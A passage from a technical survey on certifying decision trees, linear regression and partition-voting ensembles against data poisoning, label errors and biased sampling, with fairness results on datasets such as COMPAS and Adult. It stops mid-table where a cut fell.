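Without a certificate, the owner of a random forest can judge its robustness only by how it has performed under attack. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that flipping up to 20% of the labels on MNIST lowered a random forest's accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points, compared with about seven points for logistic regression, a linear model. A cleverer choice of labels might do more harm. Calzavara and colleagues developed an attack, Timber, that chooses which labels to flip by estimating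 how much each flip would damage a decision tree, and they extended it to random forests. Timber outperformed earlier attacks in effectiveness, speed or both, and the two defences they tried reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

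## Decision trees when records are missing, mislabelled or fake

Antidote allows for only one flaw in the training data, examples that someone planted. An employer who suspects past discrimination may worry instead that managers turned down good applicants because of their race, or that some groups hardly appear in the records. Meyer and colleagues extended Antidote to such cases with a tool called Antidote-P. The user states what may be wrong with the data, and the tool tries to prove that an ordinary decision-tree algorithm would make the same prediction whichever of those errors occurred.

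### Stating a suspected bias

Meyer and colleagues call such a statement a bias model. It can allow for up to *m* missing records, up to *l* wrong labels, and up to *k* fake records. Each of these allowances can be limited to records that meet a condition. A company might declare that up to 1% of the women in its files may have received an unfairly negative evaluation, and that up to 20 Black men's records may be missing. Meyer and colleagues knew of no earlier work in this area that could confine errors to one group.

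A condition can depend on the label as well as the features. In the company's bias model, only negative evaluations can be wrong, so correcting them can only raise the share of women with positive evaluations. This restriction makes the set of possible datasets smaller and easier to cover.

When a bias model has several components, the order in which they are applied matters. Suppose that the record of one well-rated woman may be missing and that one woman's rating may be wrong. If the missing record is added first, its rating may be the wrong one, so the true dataset may contain an extra woman with a poor rating. This can't happen if the rating is changed first. Antidote-P adds missing records first, then changes labels, and removes fakes last. Meyer and colleagues prove that this order reaches every dataset that any other order can reach.

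### From counts to intervals

Antidote-P follows the input down the tree in the same way as Antidote, and it too needs an interval for the share of each label in a group of training examples. If *c* of the |*T*| examples in a group have a certain label and up to *m* records are missing, the label's share lies in

$$\left[\frac{c}{|T|+m},\;\; \frac{c+m}{|T|+m}\right].$$

At the lower end, all the missing records have other labels. At the upper end, they all have this one. If up to *l* labels are wrong instead, the size of the group stays fixed and the share lies in

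$$\left[\frac{c-\min(l,\,c)}{|T|},\;\; \frac{c+\min(l,\,|T|-c)}{|T|}\right].$$

The two minimums only ensure that nobody flips more labels than there are. Both intervals are as narrow as they can be, since each endpoint is the value for some possible dataset.

As the formulas show, wrong labels do more harm than missing records. Changing a label takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, which narrows the lead by two, while adding a missing record narrows it by only one. Suppose a leaf holds 60 accepted and 40 rejected applicants. Adding ten missing rejections leaves "accept" ahead by 60 to 50, but changing ten acceptances to rejections produces a tie.

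For a bias model with all three components, the worst case for a label combines the worst of each. If the group has enough records to alter, the share lies in

$$\left[\frac{c-l-k}{|T|-k+m},\;\; \frac{c+l+m}{|T|-k+m}\right].$$

With four missing, four mislabelled and four fake records in the leaf above, the share of acceptances is between 52% and 68%, so the leaf still predicts "accept". Meyer and colleagues show that intervals for combined errors are sound but can be wider than necessary, for example when one kind of error applies only to a certain group.

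### How a finite proof covers infinitely many datasets

If a feature can be any real number, even one missing record makes the set of possible datasets infinite. But once the algorithm has chosen a test, all that matters about a missing applicant is their label and which side of the test they fall on. If a leaf has four accepted applicants and one rejected, a missing applicant either belongs elsewhere, which leaves the share of acceptances at 4/5, or joins the leaf and makes it 5/6 or 4/6. The interval [4/6, 5/6] contains all three shares, so it covers every possible dataset.

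The same method works for choosing a test, because a test's score depends only on how many examples of each label fall on each side. Like Antidote, Antidote-P keeps every test that could be the best. After a test, only missing records that would have followed the input's path matter, but Antidote-P still allows for *m* of them because all the missing records may have followed that path.

The published proof assumes a fixed list of possible tests. But some software places thresholds between neighbouring values in the data, so including the missing records could create new thresholds. An input in a gap where a new threshold might appear could fall on either side of it. Owners of such software should check that the certificate allows for both.

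### The hiring example

Meyer and colleagues illustrate the method with nine job applicants whose exam marks are 0 to 3 and 5 to 9. The employer rejected everyone with 3 or less and accepted everyone else except a Black applicant with an 8. The applicant with a 1 was also Black. The best single test is whether the mark is at most 3. A new Black applicant with a 7 falls in the upper group, where the employer accepted four out of five, so the tree predicts "accept".

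Now suppose the employer may have wrongly rejected one Black applicant. There are three possible datasets: the original, one with the rejection at 1 changed to an acceptance, and one with the rejection at 8 changed to an acceptance. The test at 3 remains the best in all three. In the upper group, the share of acceptances is 0.8 in the first two datasets and 1 in the third. The interval [0.8, 1] lies above one half, so the prediction for the new applicant is robust. If any one of the nine labels could be wrong, the interval for this group would be [0.6, 1].

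With only three datasets, we can check this by hand, but the interval rules are too loose for such a small example. Meyer and colleagues write that their method keeps only the test at 3, but by their formulas that test could score as high as 4, and a test at 7 as low as 2.6. Since lower scores are better, following the formulas exactly would keep both tests. The test at 7 would put the new applicant in a group of seven with three or four acceptances, so the method would issue no certificate. As with Antidote's thirteen numbers, this looseness matters much less when the suspect records are a tiny share of the data.

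### Certification rates

The main experiments use three datasets about people: Adult (32,561 training records), COMPAS (4,629) and Drug Consumption (1,262), which relates drug use to personality. For each, Meyer and colleagues chose the smallest tree depth at which another level would improve accuracy by no more than 1%. This gave two levels of tests for Adult (83% accuracy) and a single test each for COMPAS (64%) and Drug Consumption (76%). When several tests were possible, Antidote-P kept the cases separate, which takes a lot of memory.

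The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified when the stated share of the training set may be missing or mislabelled. In the rows for one group, errors involve only Black people recorded as reoffending in COMPAS, and only women labelled low-income in Adult. A dash marks runs that needed more than 96 GB of memory.

| What may be wrong | Dataset | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |
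|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing records | Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Missing records | COMPAS | 89.0 | 81.9 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Missing records | Adult | 96.0 | 86.9 | 72.8 | 60.9 | – | – |
| Missing records, one group | COMPAS | 89.0 | 89.0 | 81.9 | 52.9 | 47.8 | 42.3 |
| Missing records, one group | Adult | 98.8 | 97.2 | 86.6 | 73.0 | 62.0 | 31.6 |
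| Wrong labels | Drug Consumption | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 7.1 |
| Wrong labels | COMPAS | 81.9 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Wrong labels | Adult | 95.8 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | – | – |
| Wrong labels, one group | COMPAS | 89.0 | 81.9 | 71.5 | 50.5 | 43.2 | 24.2 |
| Wrong labels, one group | Adult | 98.6 | 97.0 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 45.4 | 25.8 |

The percentages correspond to small numbers of people. On COMPAS, 0.4% is about 19 training records and 1% is about 46. On Drug Consumption, the certification rate falls from 85.1% with roughly nine wrong labels to 7.1% with roughly thirteen. A tree with a single test has only two leaves, so many people probably lose their certificates at the same time once the bounds can no longer determine a leaf's prediction or rule out a rival test.

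The rate is much higher when errors are limited to one group. With 1% of labels in doubt on COMPAS, it is 24.2% if only Black people's records of reoffending can be wrong and 3.0% if any label can be.

It also pays to state the right kind of error. A wrong label is equivalent to a fake record plus a missing one with the same features. An owner could therefore cover 0.1% wrong labels by allowing for 0.1% fake records and 0.1% missing ones, but that set also contains many datasets that relabelling could never produce. On COMPAS, Antidote-P certified 71.5% of predictions under the narrower assumption and 52.9% under the wider one. (The paper's text gives 50.5% for the wider one, but in its table that figure belongs to missing records combined with wrong labels.)

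Meyer and colleagues also tested trees of depth 2 on the ones and sevens from MNIST, with black-and-white pixels. They certified 68% of the images with 1% of the training set missing, which allows more than 10<sup>30,460</sup> possible datasets, and 38% with 1% of the labels wrong.

### Separation, depth and cost

Meyer and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how well the best first test separates the labels. The impurity remaining after that test, which can be at most 0.5 with two labels, is 0.30 on Adult, 0.35 on Drug Consumption and 0.45 on COMPAS. When a test barely separates the labels, its leaves have small majorities and other tests have similar scores, so a few errors can change the outcome.

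Separation alone doesn't explain the rates, because the trees also differ in depth. In the table, Adult has the best separation but lower rates than Drug Consumption. Meyer and colleagues also ran the two smaller datasets at greater depths, and at depth 2 with 0.2% wrong labels the rates follow the order of separation: 70.2% on Adult, 55.9% on Drug Consumption and 27.7% on COMPAS.

As with Antidote, deeper trees are harder to certify, because each test shrinks the group of examples but not the number of possible errors. With 0.1% of labels wrong, or about one person, the certification rate on Drug Consumption fell from 94.5% at depth 1 to 83.8% at depth 2 and 8.5% at depth 3. On COMPAS, it fell from 71.5% to 51.5% and then 34.0%.

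Time and memory depend mainly on how many tests there are to compare. Adult has 22,100 distinct feature values, while Drug Consumption has 219 and COMPAS has 53. Most predictions on the smaller datasets took less than a tenth of a second. On Adult, a prediction took 0.6 seconds with 0.1% wrong labels, 810 seconds and 9.7 GB with 0.4%, and 5,200 seconds and 60 GB with 0.6%. At that last rate, a single processor would take two months to get through 1,000 predictions.

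### Unequal certification rates

The rates also differ between demographic groups. When any 0.4% of the labels in COMPAS could be wrong, Antidote-P certified the predictions for 50.4% of white women, 38.8% of white men and 0% of Black people. The gaps were much smaller on Adult, where the rate for Black men was about 5% below the rates for the other groups. Drug Consumption is more than 91% white, so Meyer and colleagues did not break down its results by race.

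They attribute the COMPAS gap to differences in separation between groups. The same first test is best for every combination of race and gender, but it leaves an impurity of 0.41 among white women and 0.46 among Black people. This is an indirect explanation at best, since the algorithm trains one tree on everyone and never scores a test on one group alone.

The gap could also come from the method, if its intervals are looser for Black people. To check, Meyer and colleagues took 100 test inputs from COMPAS, flipped training labels at random 10,000 times and retrained the tree each time. A prediction that changes in any of these trials is fragile, however loose the intervals are. With 3% of labels in doubt, they overturned the predictions for half of the Black women and 37% of the Black men, compared with 29% of the white women and 27% of the white men.

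These results suggest that at least part of the gap is in the data. But the evidence is thin, because the 100 people are split into four groups, some of them small. The search also found most of its counterexamples at error rates well above the 0.4% at which the certificates differed sharply. At 0.5%, it overturned only four predictions in all.

The gap depends heavily on which errors the bias model allows. Meyer and colleagues tried two accounts of racism in the justice system. In the first, the police and courts pursue Black people too readily, so some Black people recorded as reoffending did not reoffend. When up to 0.4% of labels could be wrong in this way, about half of each demographic group had certificates. A gap reappeared as this limit rose, and from 1.1% to at least 10.8%, 32.9% of white people and no Black people had certificates. It is unclear whether this gap reflects the data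 or loose bounds.

In the second account, the police and courts are too lenient with white people, so some white people with clean records did reoffend. The differences in robustness between groups then almost disappeared, and Black men, who had been among the least robust, had the highest robustness rate. Both accounts describe unequal treatment of the same two groups but lead to opposite conclusions about whose predictions are more robust.

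### Choosing the bias model

This sensitivity is the main objection to the method, since a valid certificate against missing records does not help if the real problem is unfair ratings. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, recommend that data scientists choose the bias model together with subject experts. They accept that no choice is uniquely right, because any choice involves a value judgement. If women earn less than men for the same work, one can assume that the company underpaid each woman by up to $10,000 or overpaid each man by up to the same amount. These assumptions produce different sets of possible datasets, and a salary prediction may be robust under one but not the other. In their experiments with linear models, the choice of framing again changed the gaps between groups.

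COMPAS shows how hard it can be for experts to settle the question, because the records alone can't show how large the errors are or whom they affect. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) points out that the labels record reported reoffending, which is only a proxy for actual reoffending. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) finds that even if groups offend at equal rates, racial disparities in COMPAS could be worse when measured against offences than against arrests.

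Both works use sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a conclusion depends on assumptions about the bias. *The Fragility of Fairness* warns that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security, and advises analysts to start with few assumptions and add specific ones later. For Antidote-P, this would mean first allowing wrong labels anywhere. A certificate for 19 wrong labels anywhere in COMPAS holds under both accounts of racism, provided no more than 19 labels are wrong, because each account only narrows the set of possible datasets. However, allowing wrong labels anywhere lowers the certification rate to 20.6%, compared with 50.5% under the first account.

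Instead of fixing one budget in advance, an owner can also find the largest budget at which Antidote-P still certifies a given prediction. Anyone relying on the prediction can then judge whether the data might contain more errors than that.

### Predictions that remain undecided

On COMPAS with 0.5% wrong labels, Antidote-P certified 9.3% of predictions and the random search overturned 4%, leaving 86.7% undecided. With 3% wrong labels, Antidote-P certified none and the search overturned 32%, leaving 68% undecided. The undecided shares are approximate because the certification rates are for the full test set while the search covered 100 people, but they are clearly large.

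Random flips are a weak way to find counterexamples, because most of them affect records that have little to do with the person in question. Meyer and colleagues call for a more intelligent search. For nearest neighbours, Li and colleagues later combined certification with a systematic search for counterexamples. There appears to be no such tool for trees, although part of the Timber attack by Calzavara and colleagues could help in building one. At each test in the tree, Timber marks the training examples whose labels could flip without changing the choice of test. For any flip, it then needs to retrain only the part of the tree below the first test that might change. But Timber looks for flips that lower overall accuracy, whereas a search for counterexamples would need to find flips that change one person's prediction.

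Meyer and colleagues (2023) suggest that when a prediction isn't robust, the model could decline to make it, a person could review the case, or the applicant could receive the most favourable of the possible outcomes. They note that the last option is often infeasible when jobs or loans are limited. If few predictions are robust, they recommend improving the data, using a different algorithm or not using machine learning for the task.

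This advice is harder to follow when the analysis can't tell a fragile prediction from a robust one it failed to certify. With 0.4% of COMPAS labels in doubt, sending every uncertified case to a human reviewer would include all the Black people and about half of the white women, an unknown number of whom have robust predictions. An exact analysis would remove this uncertainty, but in 2023 Meyer and colleagues still considered it impractical for decision trees. They turned to linear regression, where a formula for the trained model makes an exact answer possible when labels are wrong.

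## Linear models and group fairness rates

Antidote-P's bounds on what a decision tree might predict are often too loose to settle a case. For linear regression with doubtful training labels, *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) derives a short formula for the exact range of predictions over all possible datasets. A range is more informative than a yes or no. If a company offers a new employee $60,000, it matters whether unbiased data would have led to an offer of $60,500 or $80,000.

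### A prediction as a weighted sum of labels

Linear regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. The least-squares method chooses the coefficients θ that minimize the sum of squared errors on the training set. If each row of the matrix *X* holds the features of one training example and the vector *y* holds the labels, then

$$\theta = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

The prediction for a new input *x* is therefore

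$$\hat{y} = x^\top \theta = \sum_i z_i\, y_i, \quad \text{where } z = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top.$$

Each training label $y_i$ has a weight $z_i$, which depends only on the features. Wrong labels leave the weights unchanged, so an error of $\delta_i$ in label *i* moves the prediction by exactly $z_i \delta_i$. If each error is at most Δ in either direction, one wrong label can move the prediction by at most $\Delta |z_i|$. The effects of several errors simply add up. The worst case for *l* wrong labels is thus to change the *l* labels with the largest absolute weights, and the possible predictions are

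$$\hat{y} \;\pm\; \Delta \sum_{j=1}^{l} |z|_{(j)},$$

where $|z|_{(j)}$ is the *j*-th largest absolute weight. Some possible dataset produces each end of this range, so the method is both sound and complete.

For a line through zero fitted to three training examples with features 1, 2 and 3 and labels 2, 4 and 5, $X^\top X$ is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The prediction at 2 weights the labels by 2/14, 4/14 and 6/14, which gives (4 + 16 + 30)/14, or about 3.571. If any one label may be off by up to 0.5, an error in the third moves the prediction most, by up to 0.5 × 6/14 ≈ 0.214, so the prediction lies between 3.357 and 3.786. The label at 3 affects the prediction more than the label at 2, even though the prediction is at 2, because points farther from zero have more leverage on a line through zero.

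For yes-or-no decisions, Meyer and colleagues fit the same regression to labels coded as numbers, such as −1 and 1, and predict according to the sign of the result. With −1 and 1, flipping a label changes it by 2, up or down depending on its current value. The smallest number of flips that overturns a prediction can be found by flipping labels one at a time, most damaging first, until the sign changes. The flipped labels are a concrete counterexample, which Antidote-P cannot supply.

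### Where exactness ends

The formula remains exact if each label has its own limits. If women may be underpaid by up to $10,000 and men's salaries are correct, the calculation holds men's labels fixed and lets women's labels only rise. The formula is also exact for ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, provided the strength of the penalty is fixed in advance. If the owner tunes the penalty on suspect labels, wrong labels can also influence the prediction through that choice, as they can through the choice of *k* for nearest neighbours.

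Wrong features and missing records are harder because they change $X^\top X$, and therefore all the weights. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) handles these cases for linear models with zonotopes, geometric shapes that represent how uncertain quantities vary together. Its ranges are sound but can be too wide. Meyer and colleagues warn that their method doesn't apply directly to models trained by gradient descent or adjusted to treat groups more equally. For a neural network, the formula could cover a final linear layer fitted by least squares, but only if the earlier layers are fixed and trustworthy.

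The exact method needs a separate calculation for each input. Meyer and colleagues also give a faster but less precise method, which computes one interval for each coefficient and reuses these intervals for every input. Suppose the line in the example above may have an intercept. One label error of 0.5 can change the slope by up to 0.25 and the intercept by up to 0.667. For a prediction at 2, the intervals give a maximum change of 0.667 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.167, while the true maximum is 0.167. The interval calculation is too high because it assumes that the slope and intercept can rise together, but in this example an error that raises one lowers the other or leaves it unchanged.

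For 10,000 people in an income dataset, the exact method took 442.5 seconds and the interval method took 22.0 seconds. Meyer and colleagues (2023) report that on two datasets with 2% wrong labels, about 80% of predictions were robust, but the interval method could not certify any of them. Since the exact method takes less than 0.05 seconds per person, few owners will have reason to give up those certificates for speed.

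### How many predictions survive

Meyer and colleagues' two papers on linear models give the following percentages of test predictions that no allowed set of label flips can change. The income data come from Wisconsin and are used to predict who earns more than $50,000. The mortgage data record whether US lenders approved applications.

| Dataset | 0.1% wrong labels | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
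| MNIST ones and sevens | 98.3 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 |
| COMPAS | 96.2 | 85.2 | 72.8 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 6.7 |
| Mortgages | 93.9 | 79.4 | 61.3 | 33.7 | 16.2 | 0.4 |
| Income | 91.1 | 67.8 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 1.7 |

Because the method is exact, any prediction it does not certify can be changed by some set of wrong labels. If 1% of the labels in Income are wrong, or about 260 people's, 49.3% of predictions could change, though not necessarily all at once.

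Certification rates for linear models are much higher than for decision trees. With 1% wrong labels, Antidote-P certified 3.0% of decision-tree predictions on COMPAS and 38% on the MNIST digits. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from looser bounds and how much from trees being less stable.

When a model predicts a person's exact income, the size of the errors in the training data matters as well as their number. If 1% of the training incomes may be off by up to $4,000, 91.2% of predictions are guaranteed to stay within $2,000 of their original value. This share falls to 69.6% if the errors may reach $10,000, and to 3.6% if 2% of the incomes may be wrong.

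A stronger ridge penalty makes predictions more robust but less accurate. In the extreme, a model that ignores its training labels would be perfectly robust to changes in them, but its predictions would be useless.

Robustness also differs between groups. In four of the five US states that Meyer and colleagues (2023) compared, men's income predictions were more robust than women's, sometimes by over 20%. The earlier paper found large gaps between Black and white people in Oregon and Wisconsin, whose data included few Black people, and minimal gaps in Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland, whose data included many more. Meyer and colleagues suggest that better representation makes predictions more robust, but five states are too few to establish this.

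Restricting label errors to one group can widen the gaps in robustness between groups. When only Black people's negative labels could be wrong, robustness rose modestly for Black people but far more for white people, probably because predictions for Black people depend more on the labels of other Black people, which could still be wrong.

Meyer and colleagues (2023) use the term "dataset multiplicity" for the general problem of several plausible training sets leading to different predictions. If a bank would refuse an applicant under one plausible dataset and accept them under another, the applicant has reason to call the decision arbitrary. The harm is greater if many banks train on the same dataset, because they may then all refuse the same people. Meyer and colleagues suspect that choosing among the plausible outcomes at random could help.

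A worst-case range doesn't measure how likely a different outcome is. Meyer and colleagues consider this likelihood the most important technical question for future work. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) begins to address it for models that predict probabilities. It treats the training labels as one random draw and studies how the model would vary if they were redrawn. This gives a more typical estimate of the uncertainty, but does not certify the model against an attacker or a systematic error.

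### Rates for whole groups

Group fairness has two common definitions. Let *h*(*x*) = 1 be the favourable prediction, such as "grant", let *A* be 0 or 1 depending on a person's group, and let *Y* = 1 mean that the favourable prediction would be correct. Demographic parity requires

$$\Pr(h(x) = 1 \mid A = 0) = \Pr(h(x) = 1 \mid A = 1),$$

so a bank must grant loans to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires this only among people who deserve the favourable outcome:

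$$\Pr(h(x) = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 1) = \Pr(h(x) = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = 1).$$

The demographic parity gap measures unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favorable decisions. If a bank grants loans to 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points.

Certificates for individuals give a crude bound on this gap. Suppose that, out of 100 men, 50 are certain to get a loan, 20 are certain to be refused and 30 could go either way. Out of 100 women, 40 are certain to get one, and 30 could go either way. The approval rate is between 50% and 80% for men and between 40% and 70% for women, so the gap is at most 40 points. The true maximum may be much smaller, because there may be no possible dataset that would produce a model that approves all 30 undecided men and refuses all 30 undecided women. A bound on equal opportunity also requires labels for who deserves a loan, and past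 discrimination may have distorted those too.

### Unfairness that an adversary can force

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, asked how well any learner could achieve both accuracy and fairness. In their setting, an adversary replaces a randomly selected share α of the training examples with arbitrary data. The adversary knows the clean data, the population and the learner.

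They prove that for some sets of available classifiers, every learner can face a population and an adversary that together make it choose badly with probability at least one half. If the smaller group is a share $P_0$ of the population, the demographic parity gap then exceeds that of a better available classifier by at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0(1-P_0)(1-\alpha)},\; 1\right\}.$$

With 1% of the data corrupted, this excess is 2 points if the groups are equal in size, 5.6 points if the smaller group is 10% of the population, 26 points if it is 2%, and the full 100 points if it is 0.5%. More data does not reduce the excess, because the corrupted share stays the same.

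The proof constructs two populations that the adversary can make look identical. In a lending example, each population contains two rare types of applicant. In one population, the first type are minority applicants who repay and the second type are majority applicants who default. In the other, the types are reversed. The learner must choose between two classifiers, each of which approves one type and refuses the other. The adversary adds applicants of each type with the opposite group and repayment record until both versions of that type are equally common. The two populations then produce the same training data, so any learner will choose the wrong classifier at least half the time in one of them.

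Small groups fare worst because each example has a larger effect on their rate. Changing the outcome for ten people moves the approval rate by one percentage point in a group of 1,000 and by ten percentage points in a group of 100.

This excess is added to the better classifier's own gap, which may already be large. In the construction for a 10% minority and 1% corruption, the better classifier has a gap of 94.4 points and the worse one has a gap of 100. The construction pairs a perfectly fair classifier with a completely unfair one only when the minority is tiny relative to the corruption.

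Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that an adversary can sometimes increase unfairness without reducing accuracy, so an owner who monitors only accuracy would not notice. In such cases the excess gap is at least $\alpha / 2P_0$, or 5 percentage points for a 10% minority and 1% corruption. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) presents a practical attack with the same aim, which chooses planted examples that widen group gaps while affecting accuracy as little as possible.

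For equal opportunity, the relevant share is that of people who are in the smaller group and deserve the favourable outcome. This share can be much smaller than the whole group's, so even less corruption may be enough.

Konstantinov and Lampert also give learners whose worst-case unfairness grows at the same rate as these limits, in proportion to $\alpha / P_0$. However, the guarantees match the limits only up to large constant factors. Suppose one available classifier is best for both accuracy and demographic parity. With 0.1% corruption and equal groups, the learner's parity gap can exceed that classifier's by up to 4.8 points even with unlimited data, while the lower limit is 0.2 points. With 1% corruption and a 10% minority, the upper bound on the excess is 185 points, which guarantees nothing because a gap can't exceed 100.

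The impossibility result also depends on which classifiers the learner may choose. A classifier that grants everyone a loan is perfectly fair by both definitions, whatever the adversary does, so the result can't hold if the learner may choose it. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) obtains better results by allowing classifiers that make some decisions at random, though a bank might find this hard to defend for loans. The accuracy loss under demographic parity then grows only in proportion to α, which is the best possible rate even without a fairness requirement. Under equal opportunity, the loss grows with the square root of α, so it can be much larger when α is small.

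Another way around the limits is to use several data sources. *FLEA* (2021) offers provable guarantees for fair learning when some sources are unreliable, but it does not help an owner with a single dataset. Its experiments include five sources with two unreliable, and 51 sources with up to 25 unreliable.

Filtering out suspicious examples may harm small groups. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) finds that poisoning defences also remove legitimate examples from under-represented groups, while methods that give these groups more weight tend to amplify the effect of poisoned examples.

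### Ranges for an unrepresentative sample

Certification is more promising when the owner knows something about how the data went wrong. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (Zhu, Sabri and colleagues, 2022) studies data in which some kinds of people are more likely to appear than others, such as police records, which contain more people from heavily patrolled neighbourhoods. Any number of records may be missing, but the owner has to know which attributes influenced who got into the data.

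Suppose a bank's sample depends on where applicants live but is representative within each group and district. Within each group and district, the classifier's approval rate is then the same in the sample as in the population.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group 1 | 70% | 50% |
| Approval rate, group 0 | 65% | 45% |

If 90% of the sample in each group comes from the north, the overall rates are 68% and 63%, a gap of 5 points. But the population may be distributed differently. A group's true rate is an average of its district rates with unknown weights, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. If group 1 is the favoured group, the demographic parity gap is therefore at most

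$$\max_u \Pr(h(x)=1 \mid A=1, u) \;-\; \min_u \Pr(h(x)=1 \mid A=0, u),$$

where *u* ranges over the districts and the probabilities come from the sample. Here the bound is 70 − 45 = 25 points.

Census data can replace the bound with an exact figure. If 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 live in the north, the true rates are 66% and 51%, and the gap is 15 points. When outside statistics cover only some of the relevant attributes, Zhu and colleagues use the known weights for those and assume the worst for the rest. (Their printed formula for this case takes a maximum for both groups, but the bound requires a minimum for the disfavoured group.)

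They also use the upper bound in training, as a penalty that pushes the model towards a small gap in every population consistent with what the owner knows. They tested this on Adult and on datasets about law students and mortgages, simulating selection by removing records from the training data only. When the method used no outside statistics, the equal opportunity gap on the test data was below 5 points for all three datasets. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against missed cases, fell by about 8% on Adult and less than 1% on the others. Most existing fairness methods left larger gaps because they equalized rates only in the biased sample.

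Outside statistics reduce the loss in predictive performance. In an experiment on the Adult dataset, partial statistics raised the F1 score from 0.52 to 0.59 while keeping the demographic parity gap at zero.

The calculation behind these results treats rates in the sample as exact, although a rate based on a few people in a small district may be far off. It also depends on having correctly identified what influenced selection, which the sample alone can't confirm.

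Zhu and colleagues prove that if training on the full population would produce a fair classifier, a biased sample can introduce unfairness only if selection into the sample depends on both the outcome label and something related to group membership. In their synthetic data, this kind of selection produced an equal opportunity gap of 23.5 points, while the other kinds produced at most 1.7.

### Changes in training data or in the population

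The range from Zhu and colleagues applies to one trained model and an uncertain population, and doesn't cover how a model trained on different data would have behaved. Other fairness guarantees have the same limit. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) audits a model's group fairness when the population may shift by a stated distance. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) bounds fairness when the necessary information is split between separate datasets. Its bounds contained the true value in all 25,000 test scenarios, but for a difference-based measure they were 0.57 wide on average, often too wide to tell a fair model from a very unfair one.

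Fairness guarantees that cover the training data usually allow for only certain kinds of error or require a modified learner. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) gives a training method with a fairness guarantee when records of group membership contain errors. The method requires an estimate of how common these errors are, and its guarantee does not cover planted examples. *Fairis* (2026) addresses collaborative learning, in which several participants train a shared model and some may try to make it unfair. It limits each participant's influence on the model, but this does not by itself limit the resulting gap between groups. Neither method computes the range of group gaps that an ordinary learner could produce across all possible datasets.

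A model owner with trustworthy test data may not need such a range, because they can measure the finished model's group fairness gap directly on those data, even if an attacker poisoned its training. Test data cannot replace a pointwise certificate, because it concerns what a model trained on clean data would have predicted for one person. For group fairness, guarantees about training data matter most when the same errors may also affect the audit data.

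## Voting among models trained on different parts of the data

The certificates for nearest neighbours, trees and linear models depend on how those learners work. Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi's voting ensemble, works with almost any learner, including deep neural networks, because its certificate depends only on the votes.

### From parts to a certificate

The first step is to assign each training example to one of *m* parts with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the sum by *m* and use the remainder as the part number. The part must depend only on the example itself. If the owner instead assigned images to the parts in turn, an attacker could insert one image at the front, which would move every later image into the next part and change all the parts.

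Next, the owner trains a base classifier on each part alone. Each part gets a fixed random seed to keep training deterministic. Using a different seed for each part also makes the models' mistakes less alike and the vote slightly more accurate in most of Levine and Feizi's tests. For a new input, every base classifier casts one vote, and the label with the most votes wins. A fixed order of the labels settles ties.

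Adding or removing a training example changes only one part, so the models trained on the other parts, and their votes, stay the same. The affected model might now predict anything, but the most damaging change is a switch from the winner *a* to a rival *b*. The vote-margin formula for nearest neighbours therefore also gives the number of insertions or removals that are guaranteed not to change the winner of this vote.

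Suppose there are 250 parts, and the vote is 150 for cat, 60 for dog and 40 for other labels. After 45 changes, the worst possible result is a tie at 105. The certificate is therefore 45 if ties go to cat and 44 if they go to dog. To force the tie, an attacker would have to make each change in a different part and switch that part's model from cat to dog. The proof allows for this because the attacker may know the hash function and the training procedure. In practice, one bad photograph among 200 may well leave a model's vote unchanged, so the certificate is sound but can understate how many changes the prediction would withstand.

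### Altered images and flipped labels

Altering an image can change two votes, because the image may move from one part to another. When the hash is the sum of the pixel values, brightening one pixel by one unit is enough to move the image. A certificate for 45 insertions or removals therefore covers only 22 altered images.

Flipping a label can change only one vote, because the hash ignores labels and the image stays in its part. Levine and Feizi also built a stronger ensemble against attackers who can change only labels. Since these attackers can't alter the images, every base classifier can use features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be divided. The owner can also sort the images and divide them evenly among the parts, because the attacker can't insert an image that would move others into different parts.

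On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, each base classifier was trained with 50 labels. The base classifiers averaged 75.8% accuracy, and their vote reached 89.0%. For half of the test images, the vote was both correct and certified against 392 label flips, compared with 175 for the earlier method of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

Levine and Feizi even gave each of the 13,007 labels its own part when they classified the ones and sevens from MNIST. They first sorted the unlabelled images into two clusters by similarity, and each label then counted as one vote on which cluster was which digit. The classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of all the labels. This works because the two digits fall into separate clusters almost perfectly without any labels, and few classification problems are that easy.

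### More votes or more data for each model

The certificate can cover at most half as many changes as there are parts, just as it can cover at most half of *k* for nearest neighbours. Using more parts raises this limit but leaves each model with less data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for insertions and removals. GTSRB contains 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column shows the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images are classified correctly and certified.

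| Dataset | Parts | Examples per part | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes |
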